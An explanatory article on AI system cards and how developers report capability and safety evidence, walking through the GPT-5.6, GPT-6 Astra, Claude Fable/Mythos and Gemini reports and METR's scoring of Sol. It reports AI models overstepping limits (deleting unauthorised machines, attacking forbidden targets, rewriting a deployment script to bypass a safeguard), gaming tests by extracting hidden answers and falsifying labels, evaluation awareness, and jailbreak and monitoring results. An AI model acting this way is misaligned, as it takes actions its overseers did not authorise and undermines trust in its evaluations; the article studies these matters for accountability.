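# Safety and capability reporting for AI model releases, from small models to flagships

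## What is a system card, and what makes one model smaller than another?

A system card is a report that a developer publishes alongside a new AI model. It describes what the model can do, what harm it could cause and what the developer has done to prevent that harm. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released three GPT-5.6 models together: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers all three.

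But OpenAI did not run every test on every model. It tested all three for disallowed content, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in tool output, and health advice. Only Sol went through the simulation that forecasts how often a model will break policy in use, and of the three, OpenAI reports results on protein and DNA design tests only for Sol. Whether this coverage is enough or each size needs its own report depends on what kinds of evidence a system card contains and in what sense Luna is smaller than Sol.

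### From model cards to system cards

This kind of document began with small, single-purpose models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a machine-learning model should attach a one- to two-page record called a model card. The paper was concerned with commercial systems whose errors were discovered only after people had started using them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition software failed to detect her face, and she and others later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

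The proposed card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats with recommendations. The main requirement is that developers report results by group and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide bad results for some of the people affected. The worked examples were a smiling-face detector and a toxic-comment classifier.

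But people mostly use models inside products, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, argued that this called for a different document. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed "system cards" that describe a system's components, how they interact and what data they use. Meta's first system card, announced in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), explained how Instagram ranks posts in a user's feed. Meta pointed out that image classifiers may be used to flag harmful content in one product and to recommend posts in another. A card about the classifier alone would not show how each product uses it.

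OpenAI also used the term "system card" for the account of risks it appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A technical report describes how a developer built a model and how well it performs. The one for GPT-4 includes exam scores, benchmark tables and a section on predicting the model's performance from much smaller ones. The system card covers harm. Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe the model. It also compared an early version with few safety measures to the version it launched, and asked the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources unaided (the conclusion was "probably not yet"). OpenAI explained in a footnote that the "system" included use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model.

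That footnote still matters for families of models, because two models can have the same official risk rating but run in different systems. OpenAI serves Sol and Terra with activation classifiers, which monitor the model while it generates an answer and can stop an unsafe one, but does not mention Luna in that description.

In everyday use, people no longer clearly distinguish system cards from model cards. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi reviewed the June 2026 preview version of OpenAI's card under the heading "The System Card" and called it a model card two sentences later. He also found it a light read compared with the cards of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The July version is about eighty pages long, while Mitchell and colleagues had in mind a model card of one or two pages.

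Developers also publish two documents that are not tied to a single release. The first, a company safety framework, is a standing policy that lists the dangerous capabilities a developer monitors, sets levels for them and specifies the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and Critical if it could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI applies this policy to a release in the system card, and it placed Sol, Terra and Luna all at High for biology and for cybersecurity. The second document, a periodic risk report, comes out on a schedule instead of at a launch. It assesses the combined risk from a developer's models, which can include models that only its own staff use.

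### Four kinds of evidence

Most results in a system card concern one of four things: what the model can do, what it tends to do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it performs on ordinary benchmarks. These results support different conclusions, so a good result in one area is no reassurance about another.

Capability evaluations try to measure the best a model can do. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, written by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. A response earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio's 36 human experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its indicative threshold, the score it treats as a sign of dangerous capability, at 31%, roughly the level of an expert at the 80th percentile. Sol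 scored 55.5%, and Terra and Luna also passed the threshold. A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out, which is why OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound.

Capability tests, such as quizzes on virology or programming, don't show how a model tends to behave, because a more able model does not necessarily behave better or worse. To estimate Sol's behaviour, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with the older GPT-5.5, replaced the final reply with one from Sol, and used software to label the new replies for violations. It forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. A similar exercise on coding work inside OpenAI found that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, although the absolute rate stayed low. In one case from internal use,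 a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those.

Safeguard evaluations test how well a system resists attackers. OpenAI tested its models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It ran these tests without the classifiers that surround the models in production, so the scores measure only one layer of defence. It also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. Such results depend on the attacks tried and the protections switched on at the time.

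Ordinary benchmarks measure usefulness. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, Sol scored 60.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 51.8, after OpenAI adjusted for length because longer answers tend to score higher. Dangerous-capability evaluations also measure ability, and they differ from benchmarks mostly in the consequences of the score. A developer whose model scores above 31% on the virology questions has a reason to add safeguards, while a high HealthBench score gives no such reason.

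The kinds can also affect one another. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Models refuse some of these questions because of their training, and scoring a refusal as wrong treats it as a lack of knowledge. GPT-5.4 Thinking, an earlier model, scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct. The same answers therefore score 15 points below the threshold or nearly four points above it, depending on the scoring method.

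### What makes a model smaller

The oldest measure of size is the number of parameters, the numerical values inside a model that training adjusts. The classic example of a model family released by parameter count is OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019. OpenAI's *Better Language Models* announced a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, which the company withheld for fear of malicious use, releasing "a much smaller model" instead. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, list the releases: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Because performance tended to improve with size, they expected the potential for misuse to grow too. The gaps between releases gave them time to use findings from smaller models when deciding about larger ones.

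Researchers at Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI took the small improvement between the last two as a reason to release the full model, along with a model card based on the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues. Credibility is only one factor in misuse, however, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that motivated actors could rebuild the large model once the small one and its description were public. Students had already replicated GPT-2 independently. Staged release caused debate at the time, but some still recommended it four years later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

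Training compute measures size by the arithmetic that went into making a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard language model a common rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. Take a hypothetical model of 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens: it needs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Another with 2 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens needs 2.4 × 10²². The model with a fifth of the parameters has had twice the training compute. A developer may well prefer it, because the cost of producing each word depends on the parameters and not on how long training lasted. Some designs complicate the count further by using only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

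Distillation also weakens the link between a model's training compute and its capabilities. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that the smaller model picks up abilities that would have taken a lot of compute to learn from raw text. The smaller model's training compute excludes the resources used to develop the larger model, so it understates the effort behind those abilities.

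Performance also depends on reasoning effort, the computation a model uses on intermediate reasoning before it answers, which users can change after training. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a "max" setting and an "ultra" mode. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*, reported that "ultra" runs four agents in parallel by default. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), all three models improved strongly on a test of writing software exploits as reasoning increased. A small model given a long time to reason may therefore do better than a larger one answering quickly, and a score reported without its effort setting is weak evidence of either model's capability. Effort can also affect behaviour. OpenAI suspects that Sol overreaches in coding work partly because it is so persistent at the highest settings.

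Customers directly see only a model's name and price. OpenAI's own figures for the GPT-5.6 family show that these are only loosely related to the models' other properties. Prices are in US dollars per million output tokens, and higher scores are better.

| | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Price at launch | 30.00 | 15.00 | 6.00 |
| Price from 30 July 2026 | 30.00 | 12.00 | 1.20 |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5 | 57.7 | 55.7 |
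| Avoiding overwriting a user's data | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Resisting hidden instructions in search and function calls | 0.910 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| Keeping to policy in simulated conversations about self-harm | 0.856 | 0.947 | 0.905 |

Health performance and care with a user's data decline from Sol to Luna, in line with the models' prices. Resistance to hidden instructions does not decline in this way, and both cheaper models did better than the flagship in the self-harm conversations. Terra also scored highest of the three on the tacit-knowledge questions, at 84.1% with refusals counted as correct. Some of these gaps may be due to chance. The tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions, so one answer is worth 1.7 points, and OpenAI suspects that the test no longer separates its models well.

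Prices also change after launch. Sol cost five times as much as Luna at launch, and twenty-five times as much three weeks later, when OpenAI published *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). OpenAI credited efficiency gains across the models, the systems that run them and the software that connects them to tools, but did not say whether Luna itself had changed. If it had, the system card of 9 July would describe an older Luna. The naming scheme allows for this, because OpenAI calls Sol, Terra and Luna "durable capability tiers that can advance on their own cadence". A few lines later, it also calls them "model sizes".

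Parameter counts would show outsiders how large the three models are. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, because they can download them, but for a closed model they depend on the developer. OpenAI stopped publishing these figures for its flagships with GPT-4, when it withheld model size, hardware, training compute and the make-up of the training data, citing competition and safety. Mitchell and colleagues had allowed for this, since their model card did not require companies to reveal proprietary techniques. In the data and training section of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives neither parameter counts nor compute, and does not say whether it distilled Terra or Luna from Sol. Elsewhere in the card it calls the two "smaller", but outsiders cannot tell whether Luna is half the size of Sol or a fiftieth.

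## What does a flagship model's report contain?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol as its flagship. The main body of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than fifty figures and twenty tables. It opens with a seven-point safety overview, and the first point is that Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Some of the sections that follow give measurements as evidence, while others only describe what OpenAI decided to do.

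### Training data and use inside OpenAI

The Astra card gives as little detail about training data as the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI states that it used diverse datasets, filtered them (partly to reduce personal information) and trained the model through reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. The training section names no dataset and gives no size for the model or the data. It also notes that the scores for older models in later comparisons may come from updated versions, so they can differ from the scores OpenAI published at launch.

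The report then covers internal deployment, meaning use by OpenAI's staff and in its experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on hard hacking exercises attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards. It now encrypts saved copies of Astra, monitors all internal work in which the model uses tools, and runs alignment tests that can block a model before staff start using it. It also paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. The section describes these rules but gives no results, so readers cannot tell how often the controls caught or missed a problem.

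### Refusals and resistance to attack

The first measurements concern harmful requests. OpenAI tests the model on difficult conversations, based on real ones, that it built around cases its existing models handled badly. It runs the model without the surrounding classifiers and counts how often the response stays within policy. Astra did as well as Sol or better in every category. Because OpenAI picked hard cases, the scores are useful for comparing models but can't be used to estimate how often Astra will do harm in ordinary use. The factual-accuracy test has the same limit, since it uses ChatGPT conversations that users had already flagged for errors.

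Picking hard cases can also make a new model look better than it is. For one jailbreak test, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to break earlier GPT models. Those models score badly almost by construction, so part of Astra's lead comes from the test's design. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which helps show that Astra didn't just memorise one attacker's style, but the older models are still at a disadvantage. A second test reduces this problem because its attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns.

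It also matters how many tries an attacker gets. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts worked would be

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

OpenAI found that Astra resisted hidden instructions in third-party content in 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23%. At the new rate, fifteen independent attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time, compared with about 44% at the older rate. Real attempts aren't independent, and other attacks may be stronger. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks, tried 1,810 of its own and estimated that fifteen attempts per scenario would get through 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Astra is more robust on both sets, but Gray Swan's 8.5% estimate is probably a better guide than OpenAI's 99.79% defence rate for a customer whose agent reads untrusted web pages all day.

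Results on refusals also depend on who writes the prompts. On OpenAI's own set of severe biology requests, Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the virology questions, found that a version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it thought a model should refuse. The prompts and grading differ, so these results don't contradict each other. Astra was stricter than Sol on both sets, where Sol scored 94.3% and 66.2% respectively, but Astra also refused slightly more harmless requests.

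### Alignment

The alignment section examines whether a model stays within what its users and developer have authorised. One test was a direct response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model proves success by retrieving a secret string called a flag, and planted a second flag in infrastructure that was off limits but easier to break into. A well-behaved model should leave that flag alone, however often it fails at the assigned task. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases.

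A zero on this test is good evidence about this kind of shortcut but weak evidence about others. In a different test, which involved office work, Astra tried to get around barriers such as access-denied errors in 19% of runs, still a large improvement on Sol's 64%.

OpenAI repeated its simulation of staff coding work with 54,218 past tasks from Codex, its coding agent, to bring the test closer to real use. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user wanted to release emergency changes from an unreviewed branch of the code, and a safeguard blocked this. Astra rewrote the deployment script to allow an exception and tried again.

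The main reason for doubt is evaluation awareness, since a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Astra showed signs of suspicion in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where neither model voiced suspicion, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that evaluation awareness explains the improvement. But the check excludes only cases where a model wrote down its suspicion, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning generally reveals less about its behaviour than Sol's.

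Outside testers had the same difficulty. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra's outputs also expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

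The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got a less favourable result from a test similar to OpenAI's planted-flag exercise. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the challenge and carried out attacks such as adding malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Everything was simulated, and Astra often considered that it might be. The result is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation. However, the institute pointed out that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before acting out of bounds. Bad results therefore can't be safely dismissed because a model suspected a test, even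 though such suspicion also makes good results hard to trust.

### How OpenAI builds an indicative threshold

The capability section covers whether a model meets the High standard in biology, which concerns help to novices. No test measures this directly, so OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially the kind that people learn by doing and rarely write down. It tests whether a model has that knowledge and compares the score with those of human experts.

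TroubleshootingBench is one of these tests. Scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and microbiology wrote out laboratory procedures they had used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps so that a model couldn't just recall the text. For each procedure, they wrote three questions, each of which introduces a mistake and describes the failed result. The model has to work out what went wrong and how to fix it. After independent experts reviewed the material, the test had 52 procedures and 156 questions.

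OpenAI then gave the test to 12 other PhD experts and used their 80th percentile score, 36.4% (about 57 of the 156 questions), as the indicative threshold. Astra scored 48.4% (about 76 questions), or 63.5% (99 questions) with refusals counted as correct. Both scores are above the threshold, so the treatment of refusals doesn't affect the outcome here.

The threshold is less precise than its decimal place suggests. Among 12 people, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, so one or two individuals largely determine it. If the 12 were a random sample of such experts, there would be about an 86% chance that the true 80th percentile for all such experts lies between the fifth-best and the best score in the sample. The width of that range depends on the individual scores. Astra's 12-point margin before any adjustment leaves some room for this uncertainty, but a model scoring 38% would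 have been much harder to judge.

OpenAI uses four such tests for the High level, and it did not derive all the thresholds in the same way.

| Test | Basis of the threshold | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 78th percentile of 36 experts, rounded | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols (108 questions) | 80th percentile of 19 experts | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
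| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | Score of the experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | 80th percentile of 12 experts | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

### From scores to High and Critical

Astra passed three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted as correct, and would have passed two otherwise. OpenAI decided to treat it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three passed tests, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, no longer distinguish well between recent models. The scores alone therefore don't prove that Astra could help a novice, who might get an excellent written answer and still fail in the laboratory. OpenAI calls its decision precautionary and accepts that studies of people working in real laboratories might change it. This seems a sensible way to use imperfect tests, because mistakenly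 rating a model below High could contribute to a catastrophe, which is worse than adding some unnecessary safeguards.

OpenAI uses four prediction tasks to test for the Critical level in biology, which concerns help to experts. Three of the tasks are new and based on unpublished experiments. In one of these, the model gets laboratory results for about half of 411 mutations of a human protein and has to predict the rest. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions. Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60.

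For the three new tasks, OpenAI set the thresholds using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline in one case. None of the thresholds is based on how human experts scored on the tests. OpenAI admits that the numbers were difficult to choose and expects to revise them. Astra's below-Critical rating, which rests on its falling short on all four tasks, therefore depends heavily on expert opinion about where the thresholds should be.

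OpenAI also ran the new tasks on a helpful-only version of Astra, because its ordinary models refuse some of this work. That version scored 0.35 on the protein task, slightly below the ordinary Astra, and did slightly better than it on the other two. Refusals therefore don't seem to have kept Astra below the thresholds. These results are stronger evidence of limited capability than a low score from a model that may have declined to answer.

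A discarded test shows how a score can mislead. The model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, but was not told that exactly one would. Astra scored 0.0%, and Sol had scored 7.6%. Picking one protein at random should give the right answer about a fifth of the time, so Astra's zero probably reflects its approach to the question more than its knowledge of biology. OpenAI also found that some unfinished versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true", and it retired the test.

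In cybersecurity, OpenAI relied more on judgement. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of browser-engine vulnerabilities, even at the lowest effort tested. But OpenAI warns that the model may have seen some of these old vulnerabilities during training. In one task, it failed with the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and succeeded with that.

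More direct evidence came from long tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. The model broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took over a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours.

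Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular tested without public internet access, while OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents at a very high effort setting. OpenAI's successes also covered only two systems, a browser and a kernel, and the definition of Critical requires many. OpenAI still judged that Astra met the Critical threshold. It treats all its capability tests as lower bounds, so two successes by a largely unaided model count for more than failures elsewhere.

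The third category in the framework is AI self-improvement. Astra fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. This score was below the indicative threshold for High, and OpenAI concluded that the model does not reach that level.

### Safeguards

The card next describes the safeguards for these ratings. They must cover both people misusing Astra and the model taking harmful action on its own. To prevent misuse, OpenAI first trains the model to refuse harmful requests. A fast classifier then checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model compares the answer with a list of forbidden kinds of help and can block the answer. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts, and it gives vetted users broader access.

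What a model will do depends heavily on whether the user has vetted access. In a test of writing proof-of-concept exploits, programs that demonstrate a security flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of requests in ordinary use and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for approved defenders. Neither number alone measures Astra's ability or its risk to the public.

In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and it put fixes in place. Four private red-teaming firms, which could see some of the system's blocking decisions, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This is useful evidence that attacks have become harder to find, since the firms had better information than an ordinary attacker. It doesn't rule out further jailbreaks, and OpenAI expects any model of this type to have some universal ones.

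The final decision also involves evidence the public doesn't see. The safeguards section summarises an internal report that includes details useful to attackers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on the full report, and the company's leaders decided the protections were sufficient. Readers who check the numbers in the summary still can't tell whether the full report supports the decision.

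### How Anthropic and Google divide the material

Two days before the Astra card, Anthropic published a single *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products based on the same model. According to the card, Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Mythos as the same model without the added classifiers and puts the card at more than 200 pages. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

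Anthropic used one alignment assessment for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the June pair, because they share an underlying model. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, the company reported that misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 was low and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar. This is reasonable for responses from the shared model, but thezvi found that a wide range of biology questions sends Fable users to an older model, Opus 4.8. The Opus assessment is the relevant one for those questions.

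Mythos also differs from a helpful-only model, which developers train to refuse little or nothing. Removing an outer classifier leaves the model's own refusals in place, so a low score from Mythos on a dangerous task could still reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

Anthropic's cards also cover model welfare, meaning whether a model has interests that deserve moral consideration. None of the seven points in OpenAI's safety overview for Astra covers this. Anthropic gives its wider view of risk in a separate Risk Report, most recently from August 2026, which the *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* review treats as highly relevant background to the card.

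Google splits its reporting across more documents. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index that includes a card for the new flagship Gemini 4 Argon, describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews". Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page explains that separate safety reports contain the full evaluation results and mitigation plans, which the cards summarise.

The reports for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's flagship in late 2025, illustrate this division. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* explains how the company decided which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats to consider, and warns that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain. The capability levels come from a third document, the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (current version 2026). A reader needs all three to follow a safety claim about a Google flagship. OpenAI puts its test results and its decision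 in one card but, like Google, keeps its framework separate.

OpenAI also publishes shorter accounts of Astra. The *Safety overview* is available separately from the full card. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the scores most likely to impress customers, such as 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath. It also advertises the 100% on ExploitBench, which may partly reflect training on old vulnerabilities. People who read only the announcement may take that score at face value.

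*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi's study of earlier reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, proposes a better test of a report than its length. An outside reader should be able to trace the report's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and finally to the remaining risk. The biology part of the Astra card does fairly well on this test, because a reader can trace the High rating back to a score of 36.4% among 12 experts. The cybersecurity part is harder to follow, because OpenAI gives the evidence and the conclusion but no rule for how many hardened systems a model must break before it counts as Critical.

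### Corrections after release

None of these reports is final on the day of release. OpenAI lists changes to the Astra card on three dates in its first month. On 9 September, six days after launch, it rewrote parts of the alignment section to clarify which tests it had built after training and how the planted-flag test related to the Hugging Face incident. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, a significant change for anyone who had read the first version as a general assurance about Astra's behaviour. OpenAI also removed a chart that it thought confusing, so later readers see less evidence there.

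On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, the test of health advice, because it had configured the evaluation wrongly. The corrected score on clinicians' questions is 64.7, compared with 60.5 for Sol. The table gives only the new values, so it doesn't show how large the error was. On the same day OpenAI added an appendix to the card on two models that were not in the original release, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests. A week later it added another on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and were also not in the original release.

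Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 changed even sooner, and already had a list of corrections two days after publication. Several figures had been labeled Mythos instead of Fable. The card had also listed "max" as the reasoning effort for Fable's best result on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business, when the correct setting was "high". These errors matter because the two products have different safeguards and scores depend on reasoning effort.

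Some of the changes followed a change in the product. Anthropic had put limits on using Fable to develop rival frontier models, and it soon replaced the first version of those limits with a safeguard that switches the user to an Opus model. A web copy of the card, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, lists the resulting edits, including an amendment to the welfare section clarifying that certain concerns applied to the old version. The original PDF accurately described the earlier system but became outdated when the safeguard changed.

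Google may also update its cards, for example with new evaluations as a model improves, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Its index gives 13 October 2026 as the latest date for the Gemini 4 Argon card but, unlike the change logs from OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't list what changed.

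## What must a report state so that outsiders can judge it?

In June 2026 the nonprofit METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR (2026) calculated three answers from one set of runs: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The answers differ because Sol often cheated and METR scored the cheating in three ways. A reader couldn't interpret any of these numbers without knowing the scoring rule behind it.

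### One set of runs, three scores

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. To measure it, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The horizon doesn't show how long the model itself can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

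METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

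Suppose a model makes *s* honest successes, *c* cheating attempts and *f* honest failures on tasks of a certain length. Its success rate is one of these, depending on whether cheating counts as failure, drops out or counts as success:

$$\frac{s}{s+c+f}, \qquad \frac{s}{s+f}, \qquad \frac{s+c}{s+c+f}.$$

In ten hypothetical runs on tasks that take humans 16 hours, a model succeeds honestly three times, cheats four times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. The same behaviour can therefore give a time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time) below 16 hours, exactly 16 hours or above it.

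METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. This may underestimate Sol's ability, because it might have been able to do the same tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success assumes that it always could have, and gives more than 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, but leaves no data on several informative long tasks, so the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. Any cheating that METR missed counts as success under all three rules, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

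A confidence interval covers the uncertainty under one scoring rule but not the uncertainty about which rule to use. A report that gave Sol's horizon as "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would look careful but omit that second uncertainty, which is the main reason to doubt the figure.

The rule also affects comparisons between models, because some cheat much more than others. Gray Swan, the company that attacked Astra with hidden instructions, measured how often models exploit scoring loopholes. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch story, gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On a test with similar loopholes, the rule would barely change GPT-6.2 Astra's score but could determine Gemini 3.8 Flash's. METR says prompts and task wording also influence how much a model cheats.

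METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own numbers.

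### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria, in six groups, for what a report should include so that outsiders can judge a test. They wrote the standard after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks on chemical and biological risks, but not red-teaming or studies in which people attempt tasks with a model's help.

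| Group | Criteria | What the report must give |
|---|---:|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat in question; the scores that would show the model has or lacks the capability; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; answer format and scoring; origin and checking of the answer key; for human graders, their qualifications, procedure and level of agreement; for an automated grader, the model, its instructions and any checks on its grades |
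| Elicitation | 3 | Model version; safeguards switched on and attempts to bypass them; prompts, tools, computing limits and other methods |
| Results | 3 | Suitable summary scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | With a human baseline, the participants and their recruitment, their scores, and the time and resources they had; without one, the reason and another point of comparison |
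| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; expected near-term performance; time available to consider the results; notable disagreements |

The threat relevance criteria require a developer to explain how much a score can prove. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory skills on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert troubleshooting ability, because the test is easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score is only minor evidence of danger and calls for further tests. The developer should also state whether it set such thresholds before seeing the results.

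A report should explain how tests were scored, because small design choices can favour a model. Multiple-choice questions may contain clues to the right answer, and automated graders have given higher marks to models from their own family. A report that describes elicitation only as "custom fine-tuning" gives readers little basis for judging whether the testers got the model's best performance. Readers also need to know the type of data, the method, and limits such as the maximum number of tokens per answer.

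The number of questions lets readers estimate the uncertainty themselves. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

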